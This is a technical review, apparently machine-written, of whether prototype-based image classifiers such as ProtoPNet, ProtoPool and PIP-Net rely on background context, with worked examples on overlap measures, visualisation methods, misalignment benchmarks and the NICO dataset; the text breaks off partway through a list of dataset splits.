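# Testing whether image-explanation prototypes rely on background context

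## How prototype networks classify and explain an image

A prototype network is an image classifier that compares regions of a photograph with learned feature patterns, called prototypes, and computes a score for each class from the strength of the matches. Each prototype corresponds to part of a training photograph, so the network can show that part beside the matching region of a new photograph as a reason for its answer. For a photograph of a cow, it might show the cow's muzzle beside a muzzle from the training set.

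The user might also see a patch of grass. Suppose nearly every cow in the training photographs stands in a meadow and few of the other animals do. A classifier can then do well on similar photographs by detecting grass, but it will fail on a cow on a beach. The link between grass and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. Grass is part of the cow's context, which is whatever accompanies the object in a photograph, such as the scene, other objects or what the object is doing. Background is a narrower term for the pixels outside the labelled object. A context shift is a difference between the contexts in the training images and those in the test images, such as training on cows in meadows and testing on a cow on a beach.

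The same fault occurs in medicine. Vasconcellos et al. (2025) describe how classifiers for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on systematic differences between groups of images, because the positive and negative training cases often came from separate sources. Measuring accuracy on more images from those sources cannot reveal this shortcut, because it works on those images too.

An explanation should reveal when a classifier relies on background. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, argue that interpretability matters in high-stakes settings because it lets users verify a model's reasoning, and that users can easily identify flaws in prototype networks. On that view, if a network uses grass to recognize cows, users should see grass among the displayed reasons and notice the problem well before the network has to classify a cow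 on a beach. Prototype networks seem well suited to this because of how they produce explanations. Many other methods explain a trained classifier from outside, whereas Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed ProtoPNet, the original network of this family, so that the matches it displays are the ones that produce its class scores. Drawing a match on the image takes a further step, which introduces its own errors.

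Two designs that followed ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, changed how the network stores and trains its prototypes. ProtoPNet gives each class its own prototype vectors, ProtoPool keeps one pool of vectors for all classes, and PIP-Net shares prototypes between classes without storing any vectors. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) chose all three for their tests in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* because of these differences. The differences affect how easily a prototype can come to represent the background.

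### ProtoPNet

Classification begins with the backbone, a convolutional neural network such as VGG, ResNet or DenseNet, pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. Chen and colleagues resize each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, and the backbone and two small extra layers turn it into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell holds a vector of *D* numbers (128, 256 or 512 in their bird experiments) that describes roughly one square of the picture but also includes information from the surroundings. A prototype is a vector of the same length. The network has ten for each class, or 2,000 for the 200 species in their bird dataset.

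For every prototype $p$ and every grid cell $z$, the network computes the squared Euclidean distance between the two vectors and converts it into a similarity:

$$\text{sim}(z,p)=\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant that keeps the value finite. Identical vectors give the highest similarity, $\log(1/\epsilon)$. As the distance grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the similarity approaches 0.

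Each prototype thus yields 49 similarities, one per cell, and the network keeps only the largest. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against a head prototype of Brewer's sparrow. Ignoring $\epsilon$, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. Taking the maximum discards the position of the match, so a strong match in a corner of the picture counts as much as an equally strong one in the middle of the bird.

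For each class, the final layer multiplies every prototype's score by a weight and adds the results. A softmax function then turns these sums into probabilities. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. In another of the paper's examples, an image of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 on a head prototype and 4.392 on a wing prototype, so at the starting weights they would add 10.891 to the score for that species. A branch prototype assigned to the same species would add to the score in the same way.

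Training runs in three stages, which can repeat. During the opening stage the final weights stay fixed while the procedure adjusts the backbone and the prototypes to minimise

$$\text{CrsEnt}+\lambda_1\,\text{Clst}+\lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$$

CrsEnt is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the influence of the other two terms. For $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and with $P_{y_i}$ standing for the prototypes of the correct class, these are

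$$\text{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{p\in P_{y_i}}\min_{z\in f(x_i)}\lVert z-p\rVert^2$$

$$\text{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{p\notin P_{y_i}}\min_{z\in f(x_i)}\lVert z-p\rVert^2$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the image's grid of vectors. The cluster loss is low when every training image has at least one cell close to at least one prototype of its own class. The separation loss carries a minus sign, so it is low when an image's cells lie far from the prototypes of all other classes.

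Next comes projection. The procedure replaces each prototype with the nearest grid vector from any training image of the prototype's class:

$$p\leftarrow\arg\min_{z}\lVert z-p\rVert$$

After projection, the prototype is the network's encoding of a piece of a real photograph, and the user sees that piece. Chen and colleagues prove that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only slightly and the winning class leads by enough. The last stage refits the final weights and pushes the −0.5 entries towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a cow because it does not look like a sheep".

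Nothing in this procedure requires a prototype to represent the object. The training images have class labels but no record of where the animal is. The cluster loss requires only that *some* cell lie close to *some* prototype of the right class, so if every cow photograph contains grass, a grass prototype fully satisfies it. The cross-entropy also falls whenever grass separates cows from the other animals. In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that unconstrained prototypes tend towards the single most discriminative region, and that the cross-entropy outweighs softer penalties meant to spread them out. They are concerned with redundancy, where several prototypes of a class end up on the same part of a bird, but the argument also applies to backgrounds, because the most discriminative region of a photograph may well be outside the animal.

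ProtoPNet's training discourages prototypes of a background that several classes share. If sheep also stand on grass, a cow's grass prototype will respond to sheep photographs. That response increases the separation loss, and it also increases the cross-entropy by raising the cow score and lowering the sheep score. Training does not discourage prototypes of a background that appears with only one class, which is when the background works best as a shortcut.

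In the original experiments, Chen and colleagues also trained their main bird models on images with less background than ordinary photographs. They cropped these images to the bounding box, the rectangle around the bird, but trained some networks on full images too.

### ProtoPNet's pruning rule

Some prototypes still represented background. Chen and colleagues inspected the training patches nearest to each prototype and found that these mostly came from the prototype's own class and showed the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. When the nearest patches came from a mixture of classes, the prototype usually corresponded to background. Because the design is meant to learn object parts characteristic of a class, they added a step that automatically removes background prototypes.

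For each prototype, the rule finds the *k* training patches whose vectors are nearest to it and deletes the prototype if fewer than *r* of them come from images of its class. *ProtoMIL* (2021), which adapts the procedure to microscope slides, states the rule this way. In *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023), Wang, Liu and colleagues use *k* = 6 and *r* = 3, following Chen and colleagues.

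The rule counts class labels and ignores where a patch lies in its photograph, so it cannot distinguish a shared body part from a shared background. If cows, sheep and horses all stand on grass, a cow prototype that shows grass will probably have neighbours from several classes, and the rule will delete it. If only the cows stand on grass, all six neighbours will come from cow photographs and the rule will keep the prototype. The rule can also delete sound prototypes, because related species share body parts. *ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020), which presents a method for merging similar prototypes after training, shows eighteen bird prototypes from seventeen classes that all depict a belly brighter than the wings.

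### ProtoPool

The overlap between species led the same research group to a different design. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduced ProtoPool, in which classes draw their prototypes from a common pool. Two yellow warbler species can share one yellow-feather prototype, whereas ProtoPNet would need one for each. The pool holds 202 prototypes for the 200 bird species, about a tenth of ProtoPNet's number. The researchers also expected the smaller pool to reduce the use of background, because they attribute ProtoPNet's many background prototypes to the large number of prototypes it has overall.

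Each class has up to ten slots, and each slot is a probability distribution over the pool. At the start of training, every prototype has the same small probability in every slot. The Gumbel-Softmax technique adds random noise to these distributions and gradually sharpens them until almost all of a slot's probability is on a single prototype. The network thus learns which prototypes to assign to each class. An extra loss term penalises a class for having the same prototype in more than one slot. The cluster and separation losses and the projection step remain, but the nearest patch may now come from any class that uses the prototype.

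The other change concerns the score. ProtoPNet keeps the maximum similarity over the grid, and Rymarczyk and colleagues point out that a prototype can then score highly on an image in which *every* cell resembles it, which allows prototypes to concentrate on the background. ProtoPool's focal similarity subtracts the average:

$$g_p=\max_{z}\,\text{sim}(z,p)-\operatorname{mean}_{z}\,\text{sim}(z,p)$$

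Suppose a grass prototype has a similarity of 5 in 40 of the 49 cells and 0.5 in the other nine. Its average is about 4.2, and subtracting this from the maximum of 5 gives a focal similarity of about 0.8. A muzzle prototype with a similarity of 5 in two cells and 0.5 elsewhere has an average of about 0.7 and a focal similarity of about 4.3. ProtoPNet would score both at 5 because it uses only the maximum. The subtraction also changes training, because the adjustments now pass through all the cells instead of only the best match.

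Focal similarity penalises features that cover a large part of the image, although *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to penalise background noise. A meadow or an open sky fills many cells and loses most of its score, whereas a fence post or a feeding trough fills one or two and loses hardly anything. The penalty can also fall on the animal in a close-up where its hide covers most of the frame.

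Sharing prototypes between classes removes part of the pressure against background prototypes that ProtoPNet had. In ProtoPNet, a cow prototype that matched grass was penalized if it also responded to sheep images. In ProtoPool, cows, sheep and horses can all assign a slot to the same grass prototype, which helps distinguish them from whales and seals, while their remaining slots distinguish them from one another. Backgrounds are easy to share because meadows look much alike whichever animal is in them. A small pool leaves less room for prototypes that don't aid classification, but this doesn't exclude a shared grass prototype, since it does aid classification.

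### PIP-Net

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues raise a different problem in *PIP-Net*, which is that a prototype's matches may look nothing alike to a person. Their example is a set of clip-art pictures in which one class contains every picture with a sun or a dog. ProtoPNet's losses draw images of the same class towards the same prototypes, so a single prototype could stand for both the sun and the dog. In the same way, a prototype could presumably stand for both an animal and its surroundings.

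PIP-Net uses each channel of the backbone's output as a prototype, so it has no separate prototype vectors and computes no distances. The backbone again returns a grid of vectors, this time with a finer 26 by 26 or 28 by 28 cells, and a channel is one position in these vectors. The ConvNeXt-tiny backbone has 768 channels. In every cell, a softmax across the channels makes the values positive and sum to 1, so each value is roughly the probability that the cell shows that prototype. A channel's presence score, between 0 and 1, is its largest value anywhere on the grid. PIP-Net needs no projection step, and users see the training patches on which a channel is most active.

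The prototypes take shape before the network uses any class labels. For each training image, the procedure makes two altered views that a person would still consider similar, and compares them cell by cell. If $z'_{h,w}$ and $z''_{h,w}$ are the vectors for the same patch in the two views, on a grid of $H$ by $W$ cells, the alignment loss is

$$L_A=-\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\left(z'_{h,w}\cdot z''_{h,w}\right)$$

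The dot product reaches 1, and the loss 0, only when both views have all their weight on the same channel. This loss alone would allow a useless solution in which one channel is active everywhere, so a second term, the tanh loss, penalises any channel that is absent from a whole batch of images. A later stage of training adds a classification loss and a final layer with non-negative weights. Each class score is a weighted sum of the presence scores, and a modified scoring function used during training drives unneeded weights towards zero.

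The early training treats the cow and the meadow alike. The alignment loss covers every cell of the grid, so each patch of grass must be assigned to some channel, just as each patch of hide must. Both views come from the same photograph, so the cow's setting doesn't change between them. Nauta and colleagues expect scenery among the prototypes. They designed the tanh loss so that it doesn't depend on how often a channel appears, because some prototypes, such as sky, naturally occur more often than others. They also mention "tree leaves" as a prototype that could make sense to a person without being part of any object.

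The final layer determines whether such a channel affects the answer. If leaves or grass do not help to separate the classes, training should push the channel's weights to zero. If grass does predict "cow" in the training photographs, its channel can keep a positive weight for cows, and for sheep and horses too. Because weights cannot be negative, grass cannot directly lower the score for "whale", but raising the score for "cow" has much the same effect on which class wins. PIP-Net's advantage may be that its channels are easier to interpret. A channel formed by matching similar image patches should represent grass alone, which a user can recognise more easily than a mixture of grass and hoof.

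ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net learn from class labels without any information about where the object is. In the later prototype network of *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025), a separate module estimates during the first stage of training which patches belong to the foreground. This gives the network a distinction between object and background that the other three lack.

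## What it means for a prototype to rely on the background, and how it is measured

A user who sees a patch of grass as a reason for the answer "cow" may conclude that the network relies on the background and will go wrong outside meadows. That conclusion combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- The picture that the user sees lies on the background.
- The prototype's score changes when background pixels change.
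- The class decision depends on that prototype.
- The model fails when the context changes.

Each claim can be true while the one below it is false. The picture comes from a visualisation method that runs after the network has computed the score, and this method can mark grass even though the score comes from pixels on the cow's legs. Changing the grass would then leave the score unchanged. A score that does change with the grass may still have no influence on the answer, either because the final layer gives the prototype a weight near zero or because the cow class's other prototypes are enough to produce the same answer. A decision that depends on grass also need not lead to failure on other backgrounds. The grass may determine the answer when a cow's head is hidden, while the same network classifies most cows on roads correctly because their heads are visible.

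### A cow on grass and on a beach

A small network with two classes illustrates how much the final weights matter. Each class has one prototype for the animal and one for its usual surroundings. The table gives each prototype's scores for a cow in two places.

| Prototype | Class | Cow on grass | Cow on a beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | Cow | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Grass | Cow | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Wing | Bird | 0.5 | 0.5 |
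| Water | Bird | 0.2 | 2.0 |

If every weight is 1, the cow class totals 3.5 on grass and the bird class totals 0.7. On the beach, the cow's total falls to 2.1 and the bird's rises to 2.5, so the network predicts "bird". If the muzzle and wing prototypes keep a weight of 1 but grass and water have a weight of 0.2, the cow and bird totals are 2.3 and 0.54 on grass, and 2.02 and 0.9 on the beach, so the network predicts "cow" in both places. With the muzzle and wing weights still at 1, it predicts "bird" for the beach photograph only if the weight on grass and water exceeds about 0.79.

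The grass prototype is identical in both versions. It shows the user the same patch of a training photograph, and its score falls from 1.5 to 0.1 in both. The user could tell the fragile network from the robust one only if the explanation also included the weights.

The water prototype, which belongs to the bird class, causes the model to mistake the cow on the beach for a bird. A low grass score alone would not cause this error. On a road, where grass might score 0.1 and water 0.2, the cow class would still outscore the bird class by 2.1 to 0.7 with all weights at 1. Deleting the grass prototype would not fix the error either, because the cow class would still score 2.0 on the beach against 2.5 for the bird class. The water prototype scores only 0.2 in the meadow, so someone who studied the explanations for cows in meadows would have no reason to notice it.

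ProtoPNet usually displays only the few prototypes with the highest scores, which may not be enough to determine the classification. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) gives an example in which the displayed reason is a strong match with a royal penguin's beak, but the same match can occur in an image that the network classifies as an emperor penguin. Lower-scoring prototypes, which the user does not see, determine which species the network chooses. A background prototype's rank therefore does not show whether it was decisive.

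### How much of the picture lies on the background

Whether the picture lies on the background is the easiest of the four claims to measure. It requires a saliency map, which marks the pixels that a visualisation method holds responsible for a score, and an object mask, an outline that marks which pixels belong to the object. Schlinge and colleagues keep only the pixels above the 95th percentile of the saliency map, which are the top 5%. If $v$ is the set of these highlighted pixels and $m$ is the set of object pixels, their two overlap measures are

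$$\text{Object overlap}=\frac{|v\cap m|}{|m|}$$

$$\text{Background overlap}=1-\frac{|v\cap m|}{|v|}$$

Object overlap is the share of the object that the picture covers. Background overlap is the share of the picture that falls outside the object. A third measure, the inside-outside relevance difference, uses the strength of the highlighting. With $\tilde v_j$ for the normalised relevance of pixel $j$, and $m_j$ equal to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, it is

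$$\text{IORD}=\frac{\sum_j \tilde v_j\,m_j}{\#\{j:\tilde v_j m_j>0\}}-\frac{\sum_j \tilde v_j(1-m_j)}{\#\{j:\tilde v_j(1-m_j)>0\}}$$

This is the average relevance of the highlighted pixels on the object minus the average relevance of those on the background.

The measures come from a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues on support and trivial prototypes. Support prototypes lie close to the boundary between classes, and trivial prototypes lie far from it. Wang and colleagues wanted support prototypes because they had found that trivial ones often captured the background. Some trivial prototypes for two species of albatross, for example, represented the surface of the sea. To compare networks, they borrowed two measures from earlier work and described them in words. The content heatmap is the percentage of the heatmap that lies inside the object mask. The outside-inside relevance ratio is the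 mean activation outside the object divided by the mean activation inside it.

The earlier paper had no formulas, so Schlinge and colleagues wrote their own and changed the measures in the process. They replaced the ratio with a difference to make it more stable. They present their object overlap as the content heatmap under a new name, but it divides by the size of the object instead of the size of the heatmap. They also treat a *low* object overlap as good, reasoning that a prototype should cover only part of the animal. By that standard, a prototype that lies entirely on grass would be perfect, because its object overlap is zero. Background overlap, which they added as a counterpart, is a better guide to reliance on the background. It is close to what the content heatmap measured, and the two would add up to 100% if they used the same highlighted pixels.

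The original measures can also rank models differently. On uncropped bird photographs, Wang and colleagues found 48.7% of ProtoPNet's heatmap inside the bird, compared with 59.4% for TesNet, a variant that uses a different similarity function. By that measure TesNet relies less on the background, but its outside-inside ratio was slightly worse, at 39.0% compared with 37.3% for ProtoPNet.

For example, a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so highlighting the top 5% marks about 2,509 of them. If a cow covers 12,000 pixels and 1,000 of the highlighted pixels fall on it, object overlap is 1,000/12,000, or 8.3%, and background overlap is 1 − 1,000/2,509, or 60%.

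With a background overlap of 60%, this prototype lands on the cow more often than chance. The cow covers 24% of the image, so placing the highlighted pixels at random would put 76% of them on the background. If the cow filled 60% of the image, random placement would give a background overlap of 40%, and an overlap of 60% would mean that the prototype favoured the background.

The object's size also limits the possible overlap values. A distant cow of 1,500 pixels cannot contain all 2,509 highlighted pixels, so the background overlap is at least 40% even for a perfect cow prototype. For the 12,000-pixel cow, object overlap cannot exceed 21%. An overlap figure therefore means little without the object's share of the image. It is reasonably safe to compare networks on the same photographs, where that share is the same for each network, but not to compare full photographs with cropped ones, where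 the share differs.

The inside-outside difference can also mislead, because it averages relevance over the highlighted pixels on each side and ignores how many there are. If the 1,000 highlighted pixels on the cow have an average relevance of 0.8 and the 1,509 on the grass have an average of 0.6, the difference is +0.2. The positive sign suggests a focus on the cow, even though most of the highlighted pixels are on the grass.

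### Upsampling and Prototypical Relevance Propagation

All of these measures assume that the saliency map marks the right pixels. ProtoPNet originally made this map by upsampling, which stretches a prototype's 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and smooths between neighbouring values. Each grid cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The user sees the area with the highest values.

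Upsampling uses only a cell's position in the grid. But each cell's vector also depends on the surrounding image, and in a deep network the region that can affect it, called its receptive field, can cover the whole photograph. A cell over grass can therefore have a high similarity to a prototype because of a hoof in the next square. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) calculates the exact receptive field for a given architecture and uses it to determine the region to display. This gives a correct outer limit, but it does not show which pixels within the region affected the similarity.

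Prototypical Relevance Propagation, or PRP, traces a score back through the network to the pixels. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, developed it from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining ordinary classifiers. It starts with the prototype's similarity score and assigns all of it to the grid cell that produced the maximum. It then divides this amount among the numbers in the cell's vector, giving more to those that closely match the prototype. If $d_c$ is the squared difference between cell and prototype at position $c$, that position's share is

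$$\frac{\gamma_c}{\sum_k\gamma_k+\epsilon},\qquad \gamma_c=\frac{1}{d_c+\epsilon}$$

With only two positions and squared differences of 0.01 and 0.04, the shares would be about 80% and 20%. The method then works backwards through the backbone one layer at a time, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed it in proportion to their contributions, until it reaches the pixels. In the convolutional layers, only positive contributions count, so the map omits pixels that lowered the score.

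One of the paper's example photographs shows a horse in a meadow and has a watermark in its lower left corner. Upsampling highlighted that corner for one of the horse prototypes, but didn't show whether the prototype matched the grass or the text. PRP assigned high relevance to the text. The watermark appears in about 15–20% of the horse photographs in that collection, so it is a plausible shortcut. To test the maps more generally, Gautam and colleagues started from random images and gradually replaced their pixels with pixels from 50 photographs of stop signs, adding the pixels that a map ranked highest first. On average, the prototypes' similarity scores rose faster with PRP's ranking than with upsampling's.

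The same researchers placed a yellow square, like a sticky note, on stop signs in the training images of a traffic-sign classifier. When half the stop signs had the square, PRP marked it for all ten stop-sign prototypes, though more weakly for some, whereas upsampling marked it for only two. The network still recognised 94.6% of stop signs without the square, and 100% of those with it. When every stop sign in training had the square, accuracy on stop signs without it was 6.5%. Prototypes can therefore respond to a spurious cue even in a network that does well without it, if training also included examples without the cue.

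In the network trained with the square on every stop sign, the upsampled pictures again suggested that two prototypes matched the square. Removing them reduced accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6%, but refitting the final weights brought it back to 88.8%. The other eight prototypes must have carried much of the same information, although their pictures showed little evidence of it. Overlap measures would also miss this kind of reliance, because the square was on the sign itself and an object mask would place a prototype that matched it entirely on the object.

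PRP has also been criticized. *ProtoMask* (2025), which describes a prototype network that works on segmented image regions, compares PRP maps across several designs. ProtoPool's and PIP-Net's maps could be linked to a single attribute, such as the feather pattern or the grass behind the bird, but ProtoPNet's map was scattered over the image. The ProtoPNet prototype might mix several features, or PRP might describe it badly, and it is impossible to tell which from the map alone.

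### A false impression of background bias

In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme and colleagues (2023) measured how much the choice of visualisation method matters. They trained ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a related network that replaces the final weighted sum with a decision tree, on the 200 bird species and on photographs of 196 car models. For the birds, they gave ProtoPNet images cropped to the bounding box and ProtoTree full photographs. They then drew the prototypes with upsampling, PRP and a version of SmoothGrad, which averages each pixel's influence on the score over several noisy copies of the image.

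Their first experiment tested whether the maps reflect the network's behaviour. They deleted the pixels that a map ranked highest, in steps of 0.1% up to 2% of the image, and recorded how far the prototype's similarity fell. If a map marks the right pixels, the similarity falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. Upsampling had the largest area in every comparison. For ProtoTree's bird prototypes, the areas were 196 for upsampling, 181 for SmoothGrad and 153 for PRP. The areas differed less on the cropped birds, probably because even a poor map will mark part of a bird that fills the frame.

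The second experiment used the bird masks. It took the top 2% of pixels in each map and classed a prototype as background if less than 5% of those pixels fell on the bird.

| Network and images | Upsampling | PRP | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, full photographs | 35.4% | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19, cropped | 15.4% | 10.0% | 11.4% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cropped | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

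More than a third of ProtoTree's prototypes looked like background when visualized with upsampling, but only one did with PRP. Among the matching regions in test photographs, the share that looked like background fell from 51.9% with upsampling to 0.5% with PRP. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that imprecise pictures create a false impression of bias. Together with the stop-sign example, this means that upsampling can suggest a reliance on background that the network does not have, and can also hide a spurious cue that it does use.

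The figure of 0.5% is good evidence that nearly all of ProtoTree's prototypes use part of the bird, but much weaker evidence of how many also use the background. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 2% is about 1,004 pixels, so a prototype avoids the background label if about 50 of them are on the bird, even if the other 950 are all on leaves. When the researchers extended the deletion test to 10% of the image, the similarity of ProtoTree's prototypes dropped sharply only at around 7%. The top 2% therefore leaves out many of the pixels that support the score, and some of those may lie on the background.

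For ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 backbone, most of the apparent bias remained under the better method, PRP, which still placed a tenth of the prototypes on the background. With ResNet-50, the share was only 1.3%. Either the architecture or the pretraining could explain the gap, since the ResNet-50 for birds was pretrained on plant and animal photographs and the VGG-19 on ImageNet.

Because of these results, Schlinge and colleagues used PRP for all three networks they compared. They point out that upsampling uses only the similarity map and assumes the backbone preserves the position of everything in the photograph.

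### Changing pixels outside the highlighted region

Even a better map shows only where the match is in the image. Testing whether a score depends on certain pixels requires changing them. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of research on prototype networks, lists inaccurate visualisation among the field's unsolved problems and recommends using controlled changes to the image to explain matches in a way that is faithful to the model.

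Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, turned this idea into a test. If the highlighted region really contains the evidence, changing the rest of the photograph should have no effect on the prototype's similarities. They define spatial misalignment as the largest effect that such a change can have:

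$$\Delta=\max_{\bar x}\lVert \text{sim}(p,f(x))-\text{sim}(p,f(\bar x))\rVert$$

Here $\bar x$ is any version of the image $x$ that differs from it only outside the highlighted region. A value of zero means perfect alignment.

Nobody can try every possible change, so the benchmark searches for a harmful one. For each test photograph of a bird, it takes the highest-scoring prototype and draws a box around the top 10% of its upsampled map. An algorithm then works out how to change only the pixels outside the box to lower the prototype's score, makes a tiny change to each, and repeats this 40 times. The researchers record how far the box moves (one minus the overlap between the old and new boxes), what fraction of its score the prototype loses, and how the network's accuracy changes.

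| Network | Change in box location | Loss of prototype score | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

ProtoPNet's prototypes lost almost a quarter of their score even though nothing inside the displayed box had changed. The loss also depended on the backbone. It was 7.0% with VGG-16, which Sacha and colleagues describe as having a narrower receptive field than the ResNet-34 in the table.

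The table also shows that the drop in one prototype's score is a poor guide to how often the network will be wrong. ProtoTree's top prototype lost only 6.5% of its score, yet the network's accuracy fell by 12.1 percentage points. ProtoPNet's top prototype lost 23.7%, and that network's accuracy fell by 8.2 points. The altered pixels affect every prototype in a network, and whether the answer changes depends on how the network combines their scores.

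This benchmark does not isolate the background, because the area outside the box includes the rest of the bird. An alteration to the tail, for example, might lower the score of a head prototype. Altering only pixels outside the object mask would fix this, and the bird dataset includes the masks. An algorithm also optimizes the alterations to be as damaging as possible, so the results are weak evidence of how an ordinary change of scenery would affect the score. Schlinge and colleagues later used a milder version that replaces the targeted alterations with random noise around the highlighted box.

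Sacha and colleagues also showed that much of this dependence can be removed without making ProtoPNet worse at classifying birds. During training, they covered random rectangles in half of the images with noise or grey. This alone cut ProtoPNet's loss of score from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised its ordinary accuracy from 76.4% to 78.6%. When they added a penalty for similarities that change when everything outside the highlighted region is hidden, the loss of score fell to 1.7%, with accuracy at 76.5%.

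### Vision transformers

The problem appears to be worse in newer backbones such as vision transformers, which divide a photograph into patches and represent each one with a vector called a token. In every layer, self-attention lets each token take in information from all the others. After a few layers, the token at the position of a bird's head may also hold information about its wings and the branch beneath it.

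In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested how much prototype networks with such backbones depend on this mixing. On 200 bird photographs, they removed each region that a network had credited with evidence, replacing it with a plain colour, a blur or noise. ProtoPNet kept 76–87% of the evidence it had assigned to the region, depending on the replacement. When they instead removed everything except the region, 47–52% of the evidence changed.

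In another test, the networks encoded each region separately, without access to the rest of the photograph. ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds fell from 82.9% to 42.6%. Part of that drop could be because the network had never seen isolated regions in training, but retraining its last layers under the new conditions raised accuracy only to 54.3%.

Some evidence might remain after a region is removed because a prototype gives some similarity to almost anything. A control experiment makes this unlikely to be the only reason. Tomczyk and colleagues built a classifier that always encodes each part of the object in isolation, and compared it with a version that used the same parts but allowed full attention. When they replaced a part with a plain colour, the version with full attention kept 86.0% of the evidence and the isolated version kept 5.9%. The isolated version also reached 91.9% accuracy on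 birds, only 0.7 points below the version with full attention.

These findings confirm the concern behind the spatial misalignment benchmark and extend it to a type of backbone that the benchmark did not cover. They also suggest that a more precise map may not be enough, because no small highlighted region can accurately represent evidence if it is spread across the photograph. As in the benchmark, though, "the rest of the photograph" includes the rest of the bird, so the results do not measure how much of the evidence comes from the background.

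They also affect how to read heatmaps that seem to show an obvious failure. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* presents heatmaps from a ProtoPNet with a vision transformer backbone, and in both examples the most active areas lie mostly outside the object. These heatmaps show where the matching tokens are. They don't prove that the network ignores the object, because a token over the background can hold information about the object.

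Altering the image remains the more direct test, but it needs a comparison because blurring any part of a photograph can disturb a network. A lower score after blurring the grass might have little to do with grass. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) addresses this problem in concept bottleneck models, which first predict named features such as "red beak" and then derive the class from them. Its training method alters the region where a feature should be and, separately, another part of the same image with a similar area. It rewards the model when the score falls more for the intended region than for the other. The same comparison would suit a grass prototype. Its reliance on grass would be measured by how much more the score falls when the grass is blurred than when an equally large area elsewhere is blurred.

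## The NICO datasets of objects in labelled contexts

*Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification* (He, Shen and Cui, 2019) released NICO, a collection of photographs that each have a class label, such as "dog", and a context label, such as "on grass". A researcher can train a classifier on dogs in some contexts and test whether it fails on dogs in others. I.I.D. stands for "independent and identically distributed", the usual assumption that training and test images are random draws from the same source. NICO lets researchers break that assumption by a chosen amount.

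### The classes and contexts of NICO

NICO has ten animal classes and nine vehicle classes. He et al. selected them from 272 candidates in MSCOCO, an older image collection, and preferred classes that look very different from one another. To find contexts, they looked up which tags often accompany each class name in YFCC100m, a large archive of tagged photographs. They dropped tags that occurred with only a few classes and chose from the rest by hand. They then searched Google and Bing images for each class name combined with each of its contexts, and collected the top-ranked pictures. Finally, they kept pictures that showed both the class and the context, and tried to keep a similar number for each context of a class. They did not require the object to be centred.

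The collection has nearly 25,000 images, with class sizes ranging from 750 for trains to 2,156 for boats. The paper's total of 188 contexts is the number of class-context pairs, so "on snow" counts once for cats and again for dogs. Seventeen classes have ten contexts each, and buses and trains have nine each.

Besides scenes, such as a cat on snow, He and colleagues included many contexts that describe the object itself, such as its colour, shape or action. In the animal half, 32 of the 100 contexts name a colour, a marking, a posture or an action, such as "white" for bears, "spotted" for cows, "flying" for birds and "eating" for cats. Some vehicle contexts are types of vehicle, such as "sailboat", "yacht" and "double decker". If a classifier trained on black and brown bears fails on white ones, the failure is poor evidence that it relied on the background, because the animal itself has changed.

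The contexts also overlap. NICO files each image under one context, but a cow filed under "eating" may well be standing on grass. A researcher who removes the "on grass" images from the training set could therefore leave many others that show grass. He et al. listed "orthogonal contexts", which would vary independently of one another, among their plans for improving the collection.

A context named after a background can also carry information about the object. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, noticed that all the birds photographed in the sky had their wings spread. Some training methods divide the images by context and train the network to ignore whatever differs between the divisions. When they applied such a method, the network learned to ignore wings as well as sky, although wings help identify birds.

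NICO can show that accuracy drops in a new context. Because it has no object masks, it cannot be used by itself to measure how much a prototype overlaps the background.

### Four ways to split the images

He and colleagues describe four ways to divide the images into a training set and a test set:

- Minimum bias ignores the contexts and divides each class at random.
- Proportional bias uses every context in both sets but changes the proportions, so that one context may dominate the training set and be rare in the test set.
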